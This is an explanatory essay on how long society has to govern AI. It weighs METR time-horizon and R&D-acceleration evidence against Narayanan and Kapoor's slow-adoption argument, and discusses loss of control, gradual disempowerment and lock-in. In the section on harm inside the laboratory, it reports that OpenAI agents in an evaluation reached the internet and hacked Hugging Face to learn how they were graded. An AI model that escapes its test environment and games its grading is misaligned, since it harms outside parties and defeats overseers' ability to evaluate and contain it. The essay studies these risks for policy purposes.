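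METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how much work AI can do unaided. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. A correction in March 2026 cut recent values by up to 20%. METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer time horizons.

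Published doubling times differ because researchers use different periods and success rates. Going from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones, or about 167 working hours, takes about 3.4 doublings:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time from 16-hour to month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2024 | 10 months |
| About 4 months | The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), for tasks that models complete 80% of the time; Anthropic (June 2026) | 14 months |
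| About 7 months | METR's series since 2019 | 24 months |

METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March 2026, so at these rates AI would be able to do month-long tasks sometime between January 2027 and March 2028. That assumes each doubling in task length is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Trends that include this easier range may therefore make later doublings look easier than they are.

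METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

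In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to explain why he thinks the extrapolations already fail inside the companies. He finds that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. Real work involves unclear goals and slow feedback, which automatically scored tests mostly leave out. His evidence covers only a few months, but it concerns the work that would have to speed up for the argument from speed to succeed.

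Even a perfectly measured task horizon would not show how dangerous a model is, whether its developer can contain it, or what it would do if nobody were watching. A model might need only a few minutes to give someone the missing step in making a weapon, while another might spend a month harmlessly reconciling accounts. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for unsupervised work. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, with no chance to correct a failure, the model would finish it about 3% of the time.

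### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most direct figures on automation. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. The share is also a poor guide to how fast research is progressing, because Claude may be leading work that was never a bottleneck. At that point, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

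Two months later, METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on computing, staff and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

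METR disagrees with Anthropic's September finding partly because METR included newer models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. The years used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle these points, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* acknowledges. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, without saying which. By his account,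 METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could accelerate further.

In a review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, Anthropic had trouble recognising that its models had crossed a threshold it set in advance, even though its staff were best placed to see the acceleration.

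OpenAI's figures show how much its researchers use AI, but not how much it helps them. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 by late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026). METR tested AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people had made 82 improvements that together sped up training 33-fold. It gave six models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the higher ones to people.

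### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

A doubling would turn ten years of progress into five, not into a few months. For that, each improvement in AI would have to speed up research enough to produce an improvement at least as large. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the condition as a product of three terms:

**return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better algorithms > 1**

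They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been growing about threefold a year. To estimate the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, and get 6.5. The condition then holds if one extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. That extra effort would eventually make algorithms about 15% more efficient, which would add roughly one more point, matching the original gain.

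To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that works out to about 9% a point, well short of 15%, and the engineers probably overestimated their gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

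This is compatible with METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled, because AI can double the pace of progress without setting off an explosion. At 9% a point, the product is about 0.56. If other research inputs keep growing steadily, the equations imply that a loop with that product eventually makes algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without it (1 ÷ (1 − 0.56)).

By October, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated their productivity gain at about twelvefold, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Taken at face value, that doubling would meet the 15% condition if the newer model were no more than about five ECI points better. But METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence. An employee's speedup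 is also not the same as the company's, because engineers who write code twelve times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

That wait is one of several bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs, so a much larger AI workforce could have to wait for the same chips. Good data may run short, or AI may lack the judgement to choose promising research. A spurt of progress can also end when AI improves only part of a process. If two steps use equal amounts of computing and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the whole process becomes less than twice as efficient. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in that conclusion.

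A self-sustaining loop can still be slow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for the delay between an improvement in AI and the better research it leads to. If each round of improvement is 20% larger than the last, the rounds double in size after about four. That takes two years if a round lasts six months, but four months if a round lasts one month. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so the delay may already be short, though the company has not disclosed how much each model helped to build the next.

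### Forecasts of different events

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In April 2026, its forecasters estimated that task horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others published a more tentative extrapolation in September 2026, which the magazine *Exame* reported. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

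| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, in *AI 2027* | AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people | During 2027, in a scenario |
| Hinton, Bengio and others | AI can carry out research projects that take people months | By mid-2028, on some tentative extrapolations |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | An AI system could build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
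| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The institute's demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050, which together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047 on the same condition. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

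An AI system could automate months of AI research in 2028 and still fall short of the best lawyers, teachers and managers for decades. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 therefore has no reason to assume that society has until then to restrain AI research. Faster benchmark results, however, don't always mean that little time is left. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR's report as showing that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. But METR measured a twofold acceleration on well-defined tasks, and an AI system would also need a great deal of research judgement to build its successor alone.

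### From fast progress to a short window

How much acceleration a government can tolerate depends on the measure it wants. Suppose that at the old pace of progress the window would close ten years after decision-makers understood the problem. If progress speeds up by some factor, the ten years shrink by that factor, while the lead time stays the same:

| Speed of progress | Years between understanding and closing | Usable time, three-year lead time | Usable time, one-year lead time |
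|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 10 | 7 years | 9 years |
| 2 times | 5 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 5 times | 2 | −1 year | 1 year |
| 20 times | 0.5 | −2.5 years | −0.5 years |

The ten-year window is hypothetical, but it shows that even a speedup far short of explosive AI progress can leave too little time to act. The three-year measure would come too late if progress ran more than 3.3 times as fast as before. A six-year measure, such as the chip-monitoring systems Ansari reviews, would come too late at 1.7 times, which is below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. That estimate covers one company's scores on tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show that the whole window is shrinking at the same rate.

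AI could also shorten the lead time for governance measures. It can already help officials compare proposals and draft legislation, and better systems might help rival states check each other's compliance. If a measure takes half as long to put in place, AI progress can speed up twice as much before the measure comes too late. But AI speeds up some steps more than others. A model can draft a treaty in an afternoon, while states still have to trust one another enough to sign it, and manufacturers still have to replace the world's chips. AI companies also use their best models internally before officials have access to them.

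Fast progress may also stay confined to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer. Rapid gains in those fields would help developers build the next model, which could quickly shorten the time left to restrain frontier AI. They would matter much less for a rule on hiring software, because that software's effects depend on how many employers use it and how easily they could stop.

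## The argument that slow adoption leaves decades to decide

Narayanan and Kapoor make the main case for a long window in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI changes society when people and organisations use it, which happens far more slowly than developers improve their models. Organisations are slowest to adopt AI where mistakes would do the most harm. They therefore expect the effects to arrive over decades, so that governments can deal with them as they appear.

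### From a new model to a changed economy

Grubler notes that researchers who study technology usually distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this distinction to AI, and also separate one user's decision to adopt a product from the product's spread through society.

| Stage | What happens | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that make AI more capable, such as large language models | Computing costs; researchers crowding around the same ideas |
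| Innovation | Companies build products with those methods | Testing where errors are costly; know-how that organisations never wrote down |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | Learning to use it well; changing habits |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Reorganising firms; changing norms and laws |

Time horizons and benchmark scores measure progress in the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is weak evidence that it could practise law. The exam mostly tests knowledge, while the profession's most important work, such as preparing a court filing, requires judgement and has no single right answer.

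A hypothetical example shows why proponents of this argument are not very worried by fast progress in the laboratory. Suppose developers need three years to invent a capability and two to build products with it, and organisations need another fifteen to reorganise around those products, for a total of twenty years. If AI made invention ten times as fast, the total would still be 17.3 years. If AI also halved the time organisations need, the total would fall to 9.8 years.

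In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say their view would still hold if AI began to improve its own capabilities, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. They also say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. The thesis is therefore hard to test against model releases, but adoption data can still count for or against it. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk for Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected a timescale of decades, "not months or years".

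Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He expects advanced AI to speed up the later stages too, by helping companies refit factories and get through bureaucracy. In the example, this help would halve the fifteen years. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives air traffic control as a counterexample, since it still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Better technology was already available, so a more capable AI system would not by itself have removed the obstacle.

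### Where mistakes are expensive

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on high-stakes uses comes from about 50 applications in which software predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most rely on decades-old statistical techniques, and none uses a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

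Safety also limits how fast developers can learn from real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because its mistakes did no harm. Self-driving cars also learn from experience, but developing them took more than two decades because developers could put them into harder traffic only gradually. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently current AI learns from data, which could improve. But even if AI learned faster, developers would still have to show that the cars were safe, because a flaw in shared software affects a whole fleet rather than one teenager's car, and regulators need a great deal of driving data to find rare faults.

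Alexander's stronger objection is that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can consult a chatbot today without asking anyone. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures include mundane tasks. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

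The two surveys differ so much that they are probably measuring different things, and neither shows how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment. But Alexander is right that people can start using AI without their institution's approval. A health ministry that tracked only what hospitals buy would learn about some effects late. But doctors are still subject to malpractice law and professional codes, so the ministry would usually have time to respond.

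Even if slow adoption gives society decades to respond to AI's harms, that time can pass unused if nobody can agree on what caused them. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, US regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. But regulators have been slow to act on the harms that critics blame on social media companies' use of AI to choose what people see. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that much of the difference is due to how easily a harm can be traced to its cause. It is fairly easy to trace a road accident to a faulty car, but researchers still dispute what social media feeds do to people.

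Slow adoption can also delay understanding if people can learn a technology's social effects only by watching its use. The guide notes that AI companions and the delusions that some chatbot users develop surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many predicted had not happened. However, slower adoption also postpones the harm, and officials may learn from a small number of users before a whole sector depends on the product.

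### Forty years of electric motors

The historical evidence that adoption takes decades comes mainly from electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, and factories began installing electric motors in the same decade, but large productivity gains came only in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David traced the delay to the way factories worked, and in *Computer and Dynamo* (1989) he used the comparison with electricity to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity.

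A steam engine drove all the machines in a factory through shafts and belts. Owners built multi-storey factories to keep the shafts short, and arranged machines around the shafts instead of in the order of production. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an unsigned online summary of David's 1990 paper, factories around 1900 used one electric motor to drive a group of machines, and kept much of the old system. In the 1920s, owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then build cheaper single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of production, and repair one section without stopping the rest.

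Engineers had seen this potential by 1900, but it made little sense to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked. New designs appeared first in growing industries such as tobacco and transport equipment, where companies were building factories anyway. Managers also had to learn how to run the new factories. Workers needed more autonomy, so companies had to change how they hired and trained them.

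Steam was also slow to raise productivity. In an article in its magazine, the IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain's gains came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise its overall productivity much.

These cases make a delay likely for AI, but they don't show how long it will be. The factory owner's largest obstacle was the building, while an insurance company can put a chatbot on computers it already owns. The insurer still has to rewrite procedures, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for errors, and this is where AI adoption most resembles electrification. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes social media, search engines and smartphones as closer comparisons. These spread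 over years rather than decades. David himself stressed that such transitions depend on circumstances and earlier choices, so his figure of forty years won't necessarily hold for other technologies.

The forty years are also how long it took for productivity to rise, which is different from how long people had to decide. A town that chose its power line routes in 1890 might have found them expensive to change long before local factories became more productive.

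### How widely and how deeply people use AI

ChatGPT reportedly has about 1.2 billion weekly users, but businesses are adopting AI more slowly. About 18% of US firms told the Census Bureau in November 2025 that they used AI, and 22% did in July 2026 (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, August 2026; economist Alex Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, August 2026). If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of US firms would use AI by early 2031.

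Large companies are further along. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of respondents reported any effect on earnings.

The number of users measures the breadth of adoption, not its depth, which is how much of their work AI does and how far they reorganise around it. The guide similarly distinguishes deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which requires them to use it. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. For example, if 40% of workers use AI for two hours of a 40-hour week, it is involved in 2% of all work hours.

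AI has reached users faster than the personal computer, which only 20% of adults had adopted within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer was a major purchase, while anyone can try a chatbot free. They also dismiss a popular chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, because curious people will try anything that gets so much attention. They note that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. ChatGPT's reported 1.2 billion users suggest that this slowdown didn't last, though the counts may define a user differently.

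Depth of use can also change quickly. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. OpenAI then made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use rose sharply. But this change didn't reorganise anyone's workplace, which is the slow step in the electrification story.

The business figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since many companies are still working out how to profit from AI. But the figures would look much the same if AI had little to offer some of those companies. A firm that drafts emails with AI also counts the same in these figures as one that has rebuilt its operations around it. Neither survey was designed to measure AI use inside AI laboratories, armed forces or criminal groups, and this is their largest gap as evidence of how long society has to decide.

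### Two arguments, for the economy and for safety

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, and that a reader can accept one without the other. The economic argument is that better AI won't remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

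The evidence on adoption suggests that there is a long time to make decisions about adoption itself. A government considering retraining, unemployment benefits or rules for AI in schools can watch early users, try a policy and correct it. It may still act too late for some people, for example if employers stop hiring for an occupation, but most of the economy will not have changed by then.

The argument does not extend to loss of control if an AI system could cause a catastrophe before many people used it, because a slow rise in business adoption would not show how much time was left. Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) discusses a similar distinction made by the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts the argument about slow effects on jobs but thinks AI's risks in biology and cybersecurity justify extraordinary government action.

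### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their safety argument by distinguishing capability, which is what an AI system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A system might be capable of running an electricity grid, but it has no power over the grid until an operator connects it. Human power has also come largely from tools, since people today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate.

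They describe loss of control as a two-step process in which growing capability gives AI systems more power, and enough power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to ensure that powerful systems will have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first step by having operators give each system only the access it needs, monitor its actions, and install automatic shut-offs. Organisations also test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with major ones, so a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is no level of capability at which people must lose control.

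If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will have time to decide how to govern advanced AI for as long as people control how much access it gets. That depends on two further claims. The first is that AI acting alone will rarely outperform people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

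Critics think there is already evidence against both predictions. *AI is not normal technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute's projection that language models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. It also cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. But to refute the first prediction, models would have to do meaningfully better than the best forecasters, not just match them. The second prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is much harder than winning a debate. Chess gives more reason to doubt the predictions. Teams of people and computers once beat computers alone, but by about 2013 the human partner added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess unusual because it rewards rapid calculation.

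The second claim is that organisations will be careful about the access they grant AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth using, and expect regulation to cover the remaining cases. The reply in the LessWrong post is that developers racing one another may accept errors for speed, and that a single error could be enough. Alexander points out that millions of people kept asking Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, for facts after it had called itself "MechaHitler". Most of those questions were presumably trivial, so the episode is better evidence of consumers' tolerance than of how a grid operator would behave.

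### Harm inside the laboratory

Alexander's scenario for catastrophe needs only three adopters: AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories have skilled staff, early access to new models and little regulation to slow their internal use. If they used AI to build much more capable AI, they could get far before ordinary companies changed their procedures. Armed forces are also adopting AI. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study.

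An AI system can also harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. The break-in was far less serious than a catastrophe, but customers could not have prevented it by being cautious about adopting AI.

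In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treated recursive self-improvement as a minor issue. They expected automation of AI research to increase gradually, and thought external obstacles would still limit what the resulting systems could do. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if developers achieve recursive self-improvement. They think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

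Narayanan has since made the condition more prominent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In a September note on Anthropic's automation figures, he explained why he thinks those figures fall well short of a discontinuity. Many software teams now have AI write almost all their code, but they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify as a task, and he welcomes this bottleneck because it gives them a chance to oversee the process.

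In the same note, he says that "full" recursive self-improvement is where people could lose this control, and calls it a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. He is one of the best-known advocates of a long window, but this view brings him close to accepting a short one for a particular decision. A rule that keeps people involved in AI research works best if it takes effect before any developer removes them. The time left to make that rule depends on how quickly laboratories automate their research, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy does not extend it.

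### A few dangerous users

Terrorists and criminals don't need to wait for society to adopt AI either. *AI is not normal technology* considers engineered pathogens the most concrete catastrophic risk, because AI could lower the skill needed to make one even if it never acts on its own. Kapoor agrees that an attacker can do harm without "the slow process of organizational adoption", and writes that his case on misuse rests instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

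Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to do well in cybersecurity because they can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them. For biological weapons, they would rely on controls over dangerous materials and equipment, which work whether or not a terrorist used AI. They add that a model often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. For example, an email that helps a fraudster may look exactly like ordinary marketing.

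But slow adoption is a disadvantage in defending against attacks that use AI. Many defenders are hospitals, water companies and local governments, which have to buy tools, train staff and repair old systems before AI can help protect them. An attacker may need only a model and a target. If attackers could use a new capability within a month and a typical hospital needed three years to install the defence, the hospital would be exposed for almost three years. The sepsis tool shows why hospitals are right to be careful with new software, but the same care would prolong the exposure. For this risk, the decision to start strengthening defences has to come earlier when organisations are slow to change.

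### Whether the uncertainty will resolve in time

In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI system does enormous harm by acting against its makers' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Alexander doubts that the category is coherent, because unknown facts could also settle whether a nuclear war will happen, yet Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a different kind of risk.

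The comparison also leaves out that astronomers knew the date of the possible asteroid impact. This made the asteroid manageable, because they knew how long they had to take more measurements. Nobody knows when people might lose control of AI. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor think new laws against catastrophic harm would be premature. They do oppose many restrictions on who may build AI, but they support other early measures, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Those measures would help resolve the uncertainty, but even if adoption is slow, they might not do so before a point of no return.

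## Whether early choices last and missed ones come back

A government can lose a choice without passing an obvious point of no return. Under path dependence, the tendency of earlier choices to constrain later ones, changing course gets harder each year until nobody is willing to try and the arrangement is locked in. Slow adoption delays this process but doesn't prevent it. Even people who expect AI's effects to take decades therefore have to ask how quickly change will get harder, and whether a society that misses one chance to act usually gets another.

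### How changing course becomes too expensive

Suppose hospitals use an AI system to decide which patients to see first, and replacing it would prevent £4 million of future harm at each hospital. At first, replacement costs £1 million per hospital. Each year, staff rewrite more procedures around the system and connect more software to it, so the cost rises by half. Replacement is still worthwhile after three years, when it costs £3.4 million, but not after four, when it costs £5.1 million.

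The number of hospitals makes no difference in this example, because total harm and total cost both grow with it. The time for change runs out because each hospital comes to depend more deeply on the system. The number of AI users is therefore a poor guide to how much time is left to change how they use AI.

Past investment can have a similar effect. The money can't be recovered, but the equipment it paid for is cheap to keep running, while somebody would have to build an alternative from scratch. Habits matter too, because people lose skills they don't use. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that this loss can begin before a technology is ready. If firms and students expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to invest in learning it, so fewer people will be able to do it without AI.

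Companies that profit from AI can also make change politically harder, as in Kokotajlo's scenario where profitable AI has spread through the economy. If their lobbying wins favourable rules, they have more money to spend on further lobbying. A government could pay the hospitals' replacement costs if it were determined to, but concentrated corporate power may make it unwilling to try.

### If people's labour matters less

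Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose all power to change course, even without a sudden jump in AI capability or an AI system plotting to take over. In their account, governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also influence them without trying to, because governments need taxpayers and firms need workers and customers. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending, much of it from wages, makes up about 70% of the economy.

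Even brutal regimes have depended on people's work. This left their subjects some influence, and regimes that could not meet basic needs eventually collapsed. AI that did most work better and more cheaply than people would end that dependence. It would also weaken the pressure people apply deliberately, since a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott only if the boycotters have money to withhold. Firms and states that kept people in charge out of principle would tend to lose to competitors that did not.

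In the extreme version of this scenario, people cannot afford land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. In the milder version, people grow richer through investments or government payments while their share of economic power shrinks. The milder version is harder to notice because national income would be rising and most households would feel better off. Decision-makers might not understand what was happening until people had lost the leverage to reverse it.

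Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), comparing AI to oil in countries that suffer from the "resource curse". A government that lives on oil revenue has little financial reason to build schools or courts, because it doesn't need a productive population to tax. Governments that lived on taxes from AI companies would have the same incentive to neglect their citizens, and Drago and Laine warn that today's power structures could become "permanent and frozen". In an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine stresses that his main concern is society's ability to change at all, rather than inequality between rich and poor.

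Outcomes differ among oil states, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that some autocrats build welfare states because they fear revolt. They expect this pressure to weaken if AI helps rulers watch their populations and drones help suppress uprisings.

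Norway escaped the resource curse because it had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. It now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI revenue works the same way, the best time to agree on how to share it is before it arrives. Society may then have less time to decide than the ease of rewriting a tax law suggests.

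The comparison with oil has limits. Pensioners do little paid work but have much influence in many democracies because they vote. Citizens whose labour had lost its value could still vote, at least while governments respected elections. The change would also show up in public statistics. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' revenues start to resemble those of oil states. A sustained fall in labour's share of income would be another warning.

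In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. They show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people often organise against changes that threaten them. He expects conflict over AI to redirect its development, and thinks that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology exists.

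Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer "not necessarily", because companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička's objection shows that the slide is not inevitable, but people have to resist while resistance can still work. Workers whom AI can't yet replace can stop production by striking, but they might not be able to ten years later.

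### Whether AI could make institutions permanent

Even a society that had otherwise stopped changing would have rulers who die, quarrel and change their minds. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these sources of change too. They think an institution run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

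Institutions usually drift because new leaders want different things, or because later generations reinterpret the founding documents. Sometimes enemies overthrow them. An AI system could instead keep an exact record of the founders' goals and judge new cases as they would have judged them. It could store copies in many places, compare them regularly and repair any that had changed. AI systems could also do the enforcement, so the institution would not need loyal soldiers or officials.

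Extra copies make a system much less likely to lose its original goals. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and the system uses the version that most copies share. The chance of losing the original goals is 1 in 100 with one copy, about 1 in 3,400 with three, and about 1 in 100,000 with five.

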